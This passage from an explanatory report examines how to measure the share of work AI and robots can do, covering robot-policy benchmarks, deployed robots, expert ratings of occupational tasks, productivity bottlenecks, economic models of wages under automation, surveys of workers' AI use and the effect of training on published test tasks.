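Success rates vary greatly between tests, even for the same policy. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 17 percent of its attempts at RoboDojo's tasks on real robots, while two other policies each succeeded in less than 5 percent. π0.5 got at least a quarter of the way through a task in 85 percent of its attempts and at least three-quarters of the way in 39 percent, so it often started well but failed to finish. In *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 65 of 90 attempts, or 72 percent, at six tasks that included folding a towel. The policy may also have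 been trained differently for each test, but the gap shows that a success rate means little without the list of tasks.

A larger set of tasks gives a result between these two. *RoboChallenge* (2025) lets developers test their policies over the internet on 30 tasks, using ten real robots of four kinds. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), written by that policy's own developers, reports a success rate of 45 percent there, compared with 37 percent for a rival, DM0.

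Unfamiliar objects and places lower these scores more for some policies than for others. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared policies on four real tasks, such as unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Physical Intelligence's π0 succeeded about 72 percent of the time under familiar conditions and did roughly 13 percent worse with new objects. ACT, which had no earlier training on data from other robots, fell from 48 percent to 5 percent. Broad training seems to help a robot handle new objects.

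Wang and colleagues tested simulated humanoids in kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms, and success rates there also dropped sharply on new tasks. The policies that did best on familiar tasks mostly did best on the new ones too. Success rates also fell in rooms that the policies had not seen in training. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that changing the camera's position or the starting positions of the robot and objects usually hurts performance more than changing the lighting or background.

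### Robots at work

Robots already do some manual work for paying customers. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the evidence. It excludes the many factory robots that repeat a fixed programme or have a person at the controls.

| Robot | Work | Reported performance | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and storing warehouse items | Close to human speed | Works away from people and calls for help when stuck |
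| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloading boxes | Apparently faster than a person | An employee has to bring it to the container |
| Dyna Robotics' system | Folding towels for businesses | More than 200,000 towels in three months, 99% of acceptable quality | Simple, uniform items |
| CATL's humanoids | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% reliability at human speed (company claim) | One job in one factory setting |
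| Figure's humanoid | Sorting parcels | 95% accuracy for an hour (company claim) | A demonstration, about four times slower than a worker |
| Loki Robotics' cleaner | Cleaning offices and campuses | Eight-hour shifts for over six months (company claim) | People took over remotely in many unusual cases |

Almost none of these figures come from independent measurements. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse robots above 99 percent based on interviews with roboticists. They also treat long use as a sign of high reliability, but a robot that often gets stuck may stay in use because staff free it each time.

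Dyna's system reportedly folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60 percent of human speed. These figures are hard to reconcile. The robot averaged roughly one napkin every 100 seconds, so a person would need about a minute to fold one, which seems far too long.

Remote control makes it harder to measure what AI can do, because a video may not show whether a person is controlling the robot. Rivière and Denain thought that 1X's household robot Neo was probably not acting on its own in a video of it watering plants. Loki did disclose that its robots needed remote help. Such help should count the same way in a task share as a lawyer's corrections to a draft contract.

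Robots for less orderly work are mostly still in the laboratory. A robot at Berkeley held planks in place for an IKEA shelf while a person drove all the screws. Robots have cooked meat after people peeled and chopped the other ingredients, but apart from specialised kitchen machines, Rivière and Denain found none that had made a whole pasta dish or a salad. Robots have done better with laundry. Physical Intelligence reports a 95 percent success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent for harder items such as jeans, and its robot has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. It took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, but the owner can do something else in the meantime.

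### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that formal reasoning is easier to build into machines than perception and movement. Epoch AI gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s and people find very hard to do in their heads. People can easily mark every cat in a photograph, but computers couldn't do this as well as people until the 2010s.

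Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning, so engineers have more to catch up with. Epoch AI considers a skill's age insufficient as an explanation, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Natural selection also keeps improving a skill only if it helps animals survive or reproduce. Being good at communicating was of little use to an animal whose companions were bad at it.

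Evolution can't have stored these skills in the genes ready-made. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording even one byte for each would take more than 100,000 times the storage capacity of the human genome. Epoch AI concludes that genes can specify only the brain's general design, some basic instincts and its methods of learning. A child learns to pick up a cup through practice, using a learning method that evolution has refined for such tasks, while engineers have to use a cruder one.

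A second explanation is a shortage of data, since enough data can make up for a cruder method. Developers can train a language model on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they have no comparable record of what hands do and feel. The PhAIL results are consistent with this. The policies moved about 50 percent of the wooden spoons, for which they had 340 minutes of training recordings, but only 27 percent of the batteries, for which they had 134 minutes. However, the test had only four kinds of object, and batteries may be harder to pick up.

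Epoch AI uses both explanations to predict which tasks AI will automate first. It expects AI to take over a task earlier if evolution has done little to improve people at it and if developers can get far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. One clue is how much people differ at a task after the same amount of training. Some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, while nearly everyone can tie a shoelace, so AI should automate mathematics research before it automates tying shoelaces.

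Epoch AI therefore puts the abstract parts of science, software engineering, novels, music and some of senior managers' work early in the order, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. In-person jobs don't necessarily come later, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports this order. By September 2026, AI could solve nearly all the research-level problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, while the best robot policy in PhAIL had moved fewer than half the items in time.

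Navigation is an exception to the pattern that skills which evolved earlier are harder to automate. Animals moved around obstacles long before any of them had hands, yet delivery robots already carry meals along streets in parts of Japan, and thousands of self-driving trucks haul ore in mines. Rivière and Denain explain this by how much error a task allows. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is off by the same distance. Tolerance for error may therefore predict automation as well as evolutionary age does.

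Better reasoning may also help AI do manual work. *HexaShell* (2026) compares results on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test that changes the conditions of familiar tasks. The best VLA on its leaderboard succeeded 53 percent of the time. ASPIRE, in which a language model writes programs for the robot, scored 96 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 98.8 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the VLA faced five kinds of change and ASPIRE only two. A simulation also can't fully reproduce how real objects slip, bend and stick. But if the result holds on real robots, automating some manual work may not require engineers to record millions of hours of it.

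### What experts made of practical exams

In July 2022, before most of these tests existed, the OECD asked 12 computer scientists to judge whether AI and robots could do 13 tasks from German and American exams that certify workers. According to the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, these workers included nurses, dental assistants, cosmetologists, office assistants, product designers and metalworkers.

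The experts had a week to answer an online survey. For each task, they rated their confidence that AI could do it as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and marked the steps AI could do alone. They judged only the result, not whether a machine worked the way a person would. They could assume that engineers had made reasonable preparations to adapt existing technology to the task. A three-hour group discussion followed.

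The experts' average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 percent. It was near the top for written dental assistant questions and much lower for tasks that required dexterity or advanced reasoning. It was 35 percent for a manicure and 19 percent for a chemical perm. The experts thought a machine could choose the right materials for a cosmetology task but would struggle to place rods in a client's hair.

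These percentages don't measure how often a machine would succeed. An expert might choose 50 percent because she knew little about the task, or because she thought a robot could do it in some salons but not others.

The OECD counted a task as settled if at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same verdict. By this rule, the experts judged that AI could do four tasks and couldn't do five, and they reached no verdict on the other four. Seven out of 12 is a bare majority, so even the settled tasks may have divided the group. One expert's average confidence across all the tasks was 30 percent and another's was 73 percent. The four robotics specialists were more optimistic than the rest, but four people are too few to show that their expertise was the reason.

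Vague descriptions caused some of the disagreement. One task was to make a 3D computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part was a cup or a car. The instructions for the perm didn't specify the type of hair, which affects how long the chemicals should stay on. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones, perhaps because the tasks were easier or because the short descriptions left out the hard parts.

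In September 2022 the OECD tried again with nine of the tasks. It added videos and asked the experts to compare AI with the level of specific capabilities, such as dexterity and mobility, that humans need for the tasks. The videos helped, but the capability ratings caused new confusion. Some experts didn't know whether to imagine a humanoid that could do many jobs or a machine built for one. Many answered "don't know", and the OECD decided to look for other uses for the tasks.

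The ratings predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what AI can do now. The confusion is more useful because it shows what the description of a manual task has to include. "Give a manicure" is enough for a cosmetologist, but someone testing a robot also has to specify the machine, the room, how much engineers may prepare and how still the client will sit.

### Scoring manual work

Testing robots is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every trial, whereas a language model can answer thousands of test questions overnight. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes more than 800 runs of 90 seconds each, which took over 20 hours and still left time for only one attempt at each variation of a task per policy. *RoboArena* (2025) describes an evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy as typical.

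Such small numbers leave a lot of room for luck. Arkhangelskiy calculates that an examiner needs about 380 trials to measure a success rate to within five percentage points. In 13 earlier papers on robot policies, he found that researchers most often ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the papers gave a margin of error.

RoboArena shares the work of comparing pairs of policies among volunteers, but according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them. Simulated trials are cheaper, and Wang and colleagues found that three policies ranked similarly in simulation and on a real robot. But a similar ranking doesn't show that a policy will succeed equally often in both.

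A manual score also depends on the robot as well as the program that controls it. Arkhangelskiy deals with this by comparing each policy with people who drive the same robot:

human-relative throughput = average time per item with a person driving / average time per item with the policy

A failed item counts as taking 240 seconds. If a policy moves half the items in 20 seconds each and drops the rest, its average is 130 seconds. People operating the robot averaged 10.5 seconds, so the policy scores about 8 percent (10.5 divided by 130), even though its successful moves take only about twice as long as a person's. The best policy in PhAIL scored 13.8 percent.

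This score combines speed and reliability well, but it ignores how bad a failure is, so dropping a spoon counts the same as pushing a full bin onto someone's foot. Partial credit can also mislead. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks policies by the fraction of each task's goals achieved, which helps developers see progress. But a robot that finds a patient's vein, inserts the needle and then stops has achieved most of the goals and left the patient worse off.

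Rare injuries are the hardest thing to measure. If a robot does a procedure *n* times without injuring anyone, an examiner can be 95 percent confident only that the true injury rate is below about 3/*n*. After 44 safe procedures, the rate could still be almost 7 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 procedures without an injury, or 750 hours at 90 seconds each. Even then, the result might not apply to a new room or an updated policy. For this reason, Ando argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that examiners should assess the policy, the robot's body, the workplace and the people in it together, and check that the system stays safe when any of these change.

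A useful score for a manual task would give four separate figures for a particular robot in a particular setting: how often it succeeds, how long it takes compared with a person, how often it needs help and how often it causes harm. Speed and harm need separate figures because an employer could accept a slow robot that folds towels overnight, but no hospital would accept a robot that injured 1 patient in 100, however fast it was.

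### Should AGI include a body?

Some definitions avoid these difficulties by leaving the body out. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, exclude motor skill because they want to measure the mind. Intelligence doesn't change when a person becomes paralysed or an AI gets a better gripper. The OECD's experts suggested rating AI and robot hardware separately because poor hardware often hides what the AI could do.

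This argument holds where the hardware is to blame, but hardware explains only part of robots' trouble with manual work. In PhAIL, people and AI policies controlled the same robot arm and gripper, and the people moved five times as many items per hour. The people may have had a better view than the robot's cameras provided, but much of the gap probably came from deciding how to move, which is mental work just as choosing a chess move is.

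Leaving out work that depends on the body would also greatly change the result of a work-based measure. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that purely digital tasks up to their cognitive level C2 take up 44.7 percent of American labour time, and that all specialist and discovery work takes up another 6.4 percent. An AI that could do all of the digital tasks up to C2 and nothing else would score at least 87 percent on a list of purely digital work, but 44.7 percent on a list of all work. Mistaking the first figure for the second would make the share of the economy's work that AI can do look about twice as large as it is.

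Examiners can keep manual tasks on the list and still assess the AI separately from the robot. They could first have a skilled person attempt each task by operating the robot remotely, then let the AI try with the same robot and camera views. If only the person succeeds, the AI's control is at fault. If neither succeeds, the robot or its sensors may be. The task would count as incomplete in both cases, but the published result would show whether the AI or the robot needs to improve.

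## Does completing the tasks amount to doing the job?

A machine could pass a separate test for every task on a job's list and still be unable to do the job. A property manager's listed tasks might be advertising flats, checking references, drawing up leases, collecting rent and arranging repairs. One morning, a tenant reports water coming through the ceiling while an applicant is waiting for a decision and an owner wants last month's accounts. The manager has to decide what to do first, and she chooses the leak. She sends a plumber and has to tell him where the key is and that the tenant has a large dog. He finds that the water is coming from the flat upstairs, which belongs to someone else, so she can't follow her usual procedure and has to work out a new one. If the ceiling falls in, she also has to answer to the owner.

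Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index start from a clear request, so somebody else has already decided what needs doing. Setting priorities could be added to the list of tasks, but an examiner could judge it only by giving the machine several pieces of work at once.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose renting out a flat takes 20 steps, and an AI does each one correctly 95 percent of the time. If any mistake ruins the rental and the mistakes are independent, the AI's chance of completing it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To complete 90 percent of rentals, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

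The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A spelling mistake in an advertisement rarely spoils a letting, so fewer than 20 steps may matter. The mistakes also may not be independent. The AI makes one mistake per letting on average (20 × 5 percent). If all the mistakes occur in the same 5 percent of lettings, perhaps because those applicants sent illegible documents, the other 95 percent succeed, but if every letting contains exactly one mistake, none do.

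Checking and reorganising the work can also change the result. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that a check never rejects correct work and that the AI redoes a faulty step once, again with a 95 percent chance of success.

| Arrangement | Lettings with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 20 steps, no checking | 36% |
| 10 steps, no checking | 60% |
| 20 steps, checks find 80% of mistakes | 79% |
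| 20 steps, checks find every mistake | 95% |

These figures overstate how much second attempts help. An AI that misread a clause in a lease may misread it again, and repeating a step can't undo some mistakes, such as giving the keys to the wrong tenant.

Data from Anthropic suggest that Claude can complete longer tasks when users can correct it along the way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company studied conversations and automated requests from November 2025. For automated requests, Claude's success rate fell to 50 percent at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For ordinary conversations, where users can correct Claude as it works, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50 percent at about 19 hours. The comparison is rough because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and people may bring different work to a conversation.

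### Why 90 percent can mean a tenfold limit

Now suppose each letting used to take the property manager ten hours, and AI takes over nine of them without using any of her time. She still spends an hour meeting the applicants for each letting, so in a 40-hour week she can complete 40 lettings instead of 4. A better AI couldn't raise her output beyond this tenfold increase without taking over some of the remaining hour, because the rest of the work already takes none of her time.

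More generally, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − a + ac)

where a is the share of working time that AI takes over, and c is the time a person spends checking for each hour taken over. If checking takes six minutes per hour, the manager needs 54 minutes to check the AI's nine hours of work as well as her own hour with the applicants. The limit falls from 10 to about 5.3. Reorganising the work can raise it again. If she meets applicants in pairs and halves the last hour, the limit without checking is 20. She also needs enough flats to let, or she will simply have less to do.

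By this arithmetic, the last few percentage points of a task share matter most. If an AI does the tasks that fill half of a worker's time, and its work needs no checking, her output can at most double. The limit is 10 times her original output at 90 percent, 20 times at 95 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent. Improving from 90 to 99 percent therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as improving from 0 to 90 percent does.

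Finding time to check AI work is already a problem at Anthropic, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Output per person still rose, so the time needed for checking has not cancelled the gains. Anthropic sells AI and uses it far more than most companies do, so these figures are an example of heavy use rather than typical use.

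Bottlenecks also reduce estimates for the whole economy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. The estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for Claude's failures, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, likewise argue that slowly improving human tasks are "weak links" that will restrain economic growth. They find that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

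### The O-ring theory

The tenfold limit concerns time, but a weak step can also spoil the quality of everything else. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. In the version in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs:

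Z = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ

If a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs, it falls to zero when any one of them is zero. Each worker's improvement is also worth more when the others do well. Suppose one worker raises the quality of her part from 80 to 90 percent. The whole product gains 10 points if the rest of the work is perfect, but 5 points if the rest has half its possible value. David Autor, whom *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length, applied this to automation. When machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

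In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among her tasks, so when a machine takes over one, she can do the others more carefully. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

In a hypothetical case, a firm earns $1,000 for a perfect piece of work, which consists of three tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day that a worker spends on it, and the quality of the whole piece is the product of the three. The firm can also buy machines for $100 each that do one task at a quality of ½.

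| Tasks done by machine | Quality of the whole | Revenue | Revenue after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ | $37 | $37 |
| One | ½ × ½ × ½ | $125 | $25 |
| Two | ½ × ½ × 1 | $250 | $50 |
| Three | ½ × ½ × ½ | $125 | −$175 |

Buying two machines is worthwhile but buying only one isn't, so a firm that considered the tasks one at a time would buy none. With two machines, the firm also has more money left to pay the worker, although machines do two-thirds of her former tasks. Gans and Goldfarb derive more generally that automating one task changes the value of automating others, that firms may have to adopt several machines at once, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

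They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure ratings overstate how much work people will lose. The conclusion doesn't apply to jobs whose tasks are independent. If a typist's letters have nothing to do with each other and a machine types 90 percent of them, she still has the other 10 percent to type, but she has no reason to type them better.

### The last ten percent of a job

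In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), notes that this sounded more optimistic than Amodei's earlier warnings about office jobs. He reads the remark as a possible case of the focus mechanism. For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy, which may determine whether her client wins. But he adds that lawyers might instead have less work, so that firms need fewer of them.

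The outcome depends partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a firm's 100 lawyers become ten times as productive and the price of a case falls to a tenth. The number of lawyers the firm needs is then

100 × 10^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is 0.5, clients buy about three times as many cases and the firm needs only 32 lawyers. If ε is 1, they buy ten times as many and it still needs 100. If ε is 1.2, they buy almost sixteen times as many and it needs 158. Better quality can raise demand further, because people who previously did without a lawyer may now want one.

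The effect on a job also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, fewer people can handle the harder problems that remain, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most difficult part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. The Decoder gives examples of both from Anthropic's data. Travel agents would lose the planning and keep the ticketing, while property managers would lose the accounting and keep the contract negotiations.

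A worker who earns more for doing the last ten percent of a job may not keep that higher wage. Her remaining task is valuable because no machine can do it, but once a machine plausibly could, her employer has an alternative and she has less bargaining power. Employers can also change the job before then. If AI reads a hospital's scans, for example, the hospital might have its radiologists both talk to other doctors and supervise the AI, or split these duties between two specialists. A forecast based on the radiologist's old task list would miss either change.

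So far, some employers seem to be adjusting to AI mainly through hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described reduced hiring but few layoffs, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Companies that chose to buy Claude are not a representative sample of employers, and so few interviews can't show how much of the reduced hiring was due to AI.

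### Is there a most complex task?

If the last ten percent keeps workers valuable, it matters whether there will always be a last ten percent, or even one percent. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into tasks much smaller than O*NET's. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' expressions and keeping track of the lesson plan. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. People can do all the tasks, and the economy needs all of them, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

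In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital, which includes machines and computers, for each unit of labour. The table gives output and wages as automation spreads, calculated from their formulas. Both are set to 1 at the start, and capital is held fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
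| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines are plentiful and workers can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Eventually, too many workers share the few remaining tasks for an extra worker to add much. When machines can do about 91 percent (10/11) of tasks, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and a unit of each earns the same. Wages therefore fall about 85 percent from their peak while the share of tasks machines can do rises by only nine points.

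This tipping point depends on the amount of capital. With 99 units of capital per unit of labour, it would come at 99 percent automation. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race in which automation pushes wages down and investment in new capital pushes them up.

If there is a most complex task, machines can eventually do all of them, and wages fall to the return on capital however much people save. Korinek and Suh consider such a limit possible because the human brain has finite computing power. In a simulation in which machines take 20 years to reach the limit, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output grows by 18 percent a year in the long run, so the economy as a whole becomes rich, but people who own no capital may not.

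If complexity has no upper limit, some work always remains for people, and wages depend on how fast it shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh use for saving and technology, the outcomes are as follows:

- **The remaining share of tasks shrinks by up to 9 percent a year:** wages keep rising, and faster automation makes them rise faster. At 1 percent a year, they grow by about 2 percent.
- **It shrinks by 9 to 18 percent a year:** wages still rise, but faster automation slows them down.
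- **It shrinks by more than 18 percent a year:** wages collapse and don't recover, although machines never take over every task.

Korinek repeats this last warning in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In another simulation, a temporary burst of automation makes wages collapse early, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The meaning of a rising task share therefore depends on whether task complexity has an upper limit. If it does, a share of 90 percent means that the end of scarce labour is close or has already come. If it does not, the share can go from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent while wages keep growing. Early measurements may not distinguish the two cases. A share that has risen from 60 to 80 percent in ten years could reach 100 percent in the next ten if machines take over the same number of tasks each decade, or 90 and then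 95 percent if they take over half of the remaining tasks each decade. A score of 100 percent on a test cannot settle the question either, because any finite list has a most complex task, even if harder work exists outside it.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Workers in it can move to any remaining task, but a displaced cleaner can't quickly become a surgeon. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, compares free movement between tasks with no movement at all, and notes that the difference may be important to how severe the bottlenecks are. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy that depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then eventually collapse even if complexity has no limit, because the shortage holds back investment. On the other hand, people may choose to keep human judges and priests even after machines could do the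 work, so some labour would stay scarce.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes labour income as depending on how fast two things change. The shrinking share of tasks that need people reduces labour income, while AI supports it by making people more productive at those tasks. A task share measures only the first change.

### What do workers use AI for?

These models concern what machines could do, but the effects of machines on jobs depend on what people use them for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important detailed work activities from O*NET. Workers marked the activities they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used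 generative AI.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Across the four survey rounds, about 61 percent of those who read documents for technical information used it for that task, and a similar share of those who prepare research reports used it to prepare them. Nobody in the survey used it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. In a pattern Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow", about 40 percent of tasks had a rate of use above 20 percent, but none had a rate above 70 percent.

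Even the most generous version of the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues explained only 44 percent of the variation in these rates between tasks. The ratings predicted that 54 percent of receptionists would be using AI, but only 8 percent were. They predicted 20 percent for construction equipment operators, but 61 percent were using it. Bick and colleagues reported any occupation with at least 20 respondents, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

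Workers who do the same task also differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task alone explained only 11 percent of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explained 44 percent. AI's capabilities are unlikely to account for most of that difference, since workers doing the same task could mostly use the same systems. Learning may be part of the reason, because workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. However, the early users may also have been keener from the start.

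There are other reasons people may not use AI for tasks it can complete. A medical secretary may not be allowed to put patients' records into a chatbot, a bank may be liable for AI's errors, and an employer may have to connect several old databases before AI can do anything useful. People may also use AI for tasks it can't complete. A worker who gets help from AI with a research report counts as using it, even if she rewrites every page. The rate of use can therefore be higher or lower than the share of tasks that AI can complete.

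The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, uses records of conversations instead of a survey of workers. Anthropic has Claude match the conversations to O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues explain that the results are hard to compare with theirs because the number of conversations about a task depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many conversations each user needs. Suppose 10 of 40 editors each have one conversation with an AI, while 5 of 10 programmers each have 20. The programmers account for 100 of the 110 conversations, or 91 percent, although they are only twice as likely as the editors to use AI.

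A classifier that doesn't know the user's occupation can also choose the wrong task. If an economics professor asks for help with data, this would fall under her research in O*NET, but the classifier may record it as data analysis, which is on other occupations' lists. Designing computer systems accounts for 16.7 percent of use in the Anthropic data that Bick and colleagues examined, compared with 2 percent in their survey. Across all 332 intermediate activities, the correlation between the two sources is only 0.34.

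For the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) also asked users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Their estimates were generally higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude, but lower than the share a language model could do in theory. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

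People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that requires judgement and knowledge of the context, and many mentioned building trust and managing people. Experienced workers may see parts of the job that a task list omits, or they may overrate their own importance. The sample also overrepresents computing and mathematics, which employed about 30 percent of respondents but 4 percent of American workers.

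How much people delegate also depends on the product. In a 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic classified 77 percent of businesses' use through its programming interface as automation, in which Claude does the task with little human input, compared with about 50 percent of use on its chat website. In the 2026 edition, people who wrote blog posts in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. Those who wrote them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, typically gave a single instruction. The same kind of task can therefore look like collaboration in one product and automation in another, and neither label measures the quality of the result.

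### What happens when new tasks appear?

Automation often changes a job before eliminating it. After factories introduced power looms, weavers kept working in large numbers but spent more of their time fixing faults and looking after several looms at once. A list of weavers' tasks from before the change would have left out much of this new work. A recent example of such new work is the building of monitoring tools by Anthropic's employees.

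Suppose AI can do 30 of the 40 hours of work in the property manager's week, or 75 percent. Her employer then adds 20 hours of new work that AI can't do, such as reviewing its decisions and dealing with tenants who dispute them. The AI still scores 75 percent on the old task list, but it scores 50 percent, or 30 hours out of 60, on a list that includes the new work. This is another reason to report scores on both lists.

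Korinek and Suh argue that new tasks are new only at the level of detail O*NET uses, and are made up of smaller tasks that already existed. Writing instructions for an AI became a separate task only recently, but people have long had to decide what they want, write a request, read the answer and judge whether to try again. If Korinek and Suh are right, a machine that had mastered all the small tasks could also do jobs that don't exist yet. But a list of these small tasks would have to include planning and keeping track of the plan, and nobody has written such a list. Until someone does, a high score on O*NET's tasks is weak evidence of how well a machine would handle new ones.

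### What happens when developers train on the test?

AI developers can also train their systems on the tasks in a published list. Suppose a list of 1,000 tasks is a fair sample of a much larger body of work, and an AI can do half the tasks on the list and half the work outside it. Its developer then trains it on 200 of the tasks it failed until it passes them all, which raises its score on the list from 50 to 70 percent. If the training helps only a tenth as much with work outside the list, the AI can now do 52 percent of that work, and the published score overstates its ability there by 18 points.

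Training on the tasks is harmless if the list contains all the work. Someone whose whole job is to answer the same 50 questions has learned the job once she has learned the answers. Training on the tasks becomes a problem when they are only a sample of the work, as they are in every test of AI on occupational tasks. Testing the AI on secret tasks from the same occupations would reveal the problem, since the AI in the example would score only about 52 percent on them.

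Keeping the tasks secret doesn't help if the test leaves out part of the job. A developer who trains an AI on thousands of separate, clearly worded requests may make it excellent at them without improving how it handles a leak that turns out to come from the flat upstairs. An examiner could test this by giving the AI a simulated month as a property manager, with interruptions, missing information, conflicting demands and a few mistakes by other people. The examiner would score the state of the flats, the accounts and the tenants' complaints at the end, and would change the events each time so that developers couldn't train on them. Such a test would cost far more than a set of separate tasks, and each simulated month would produce only one result.
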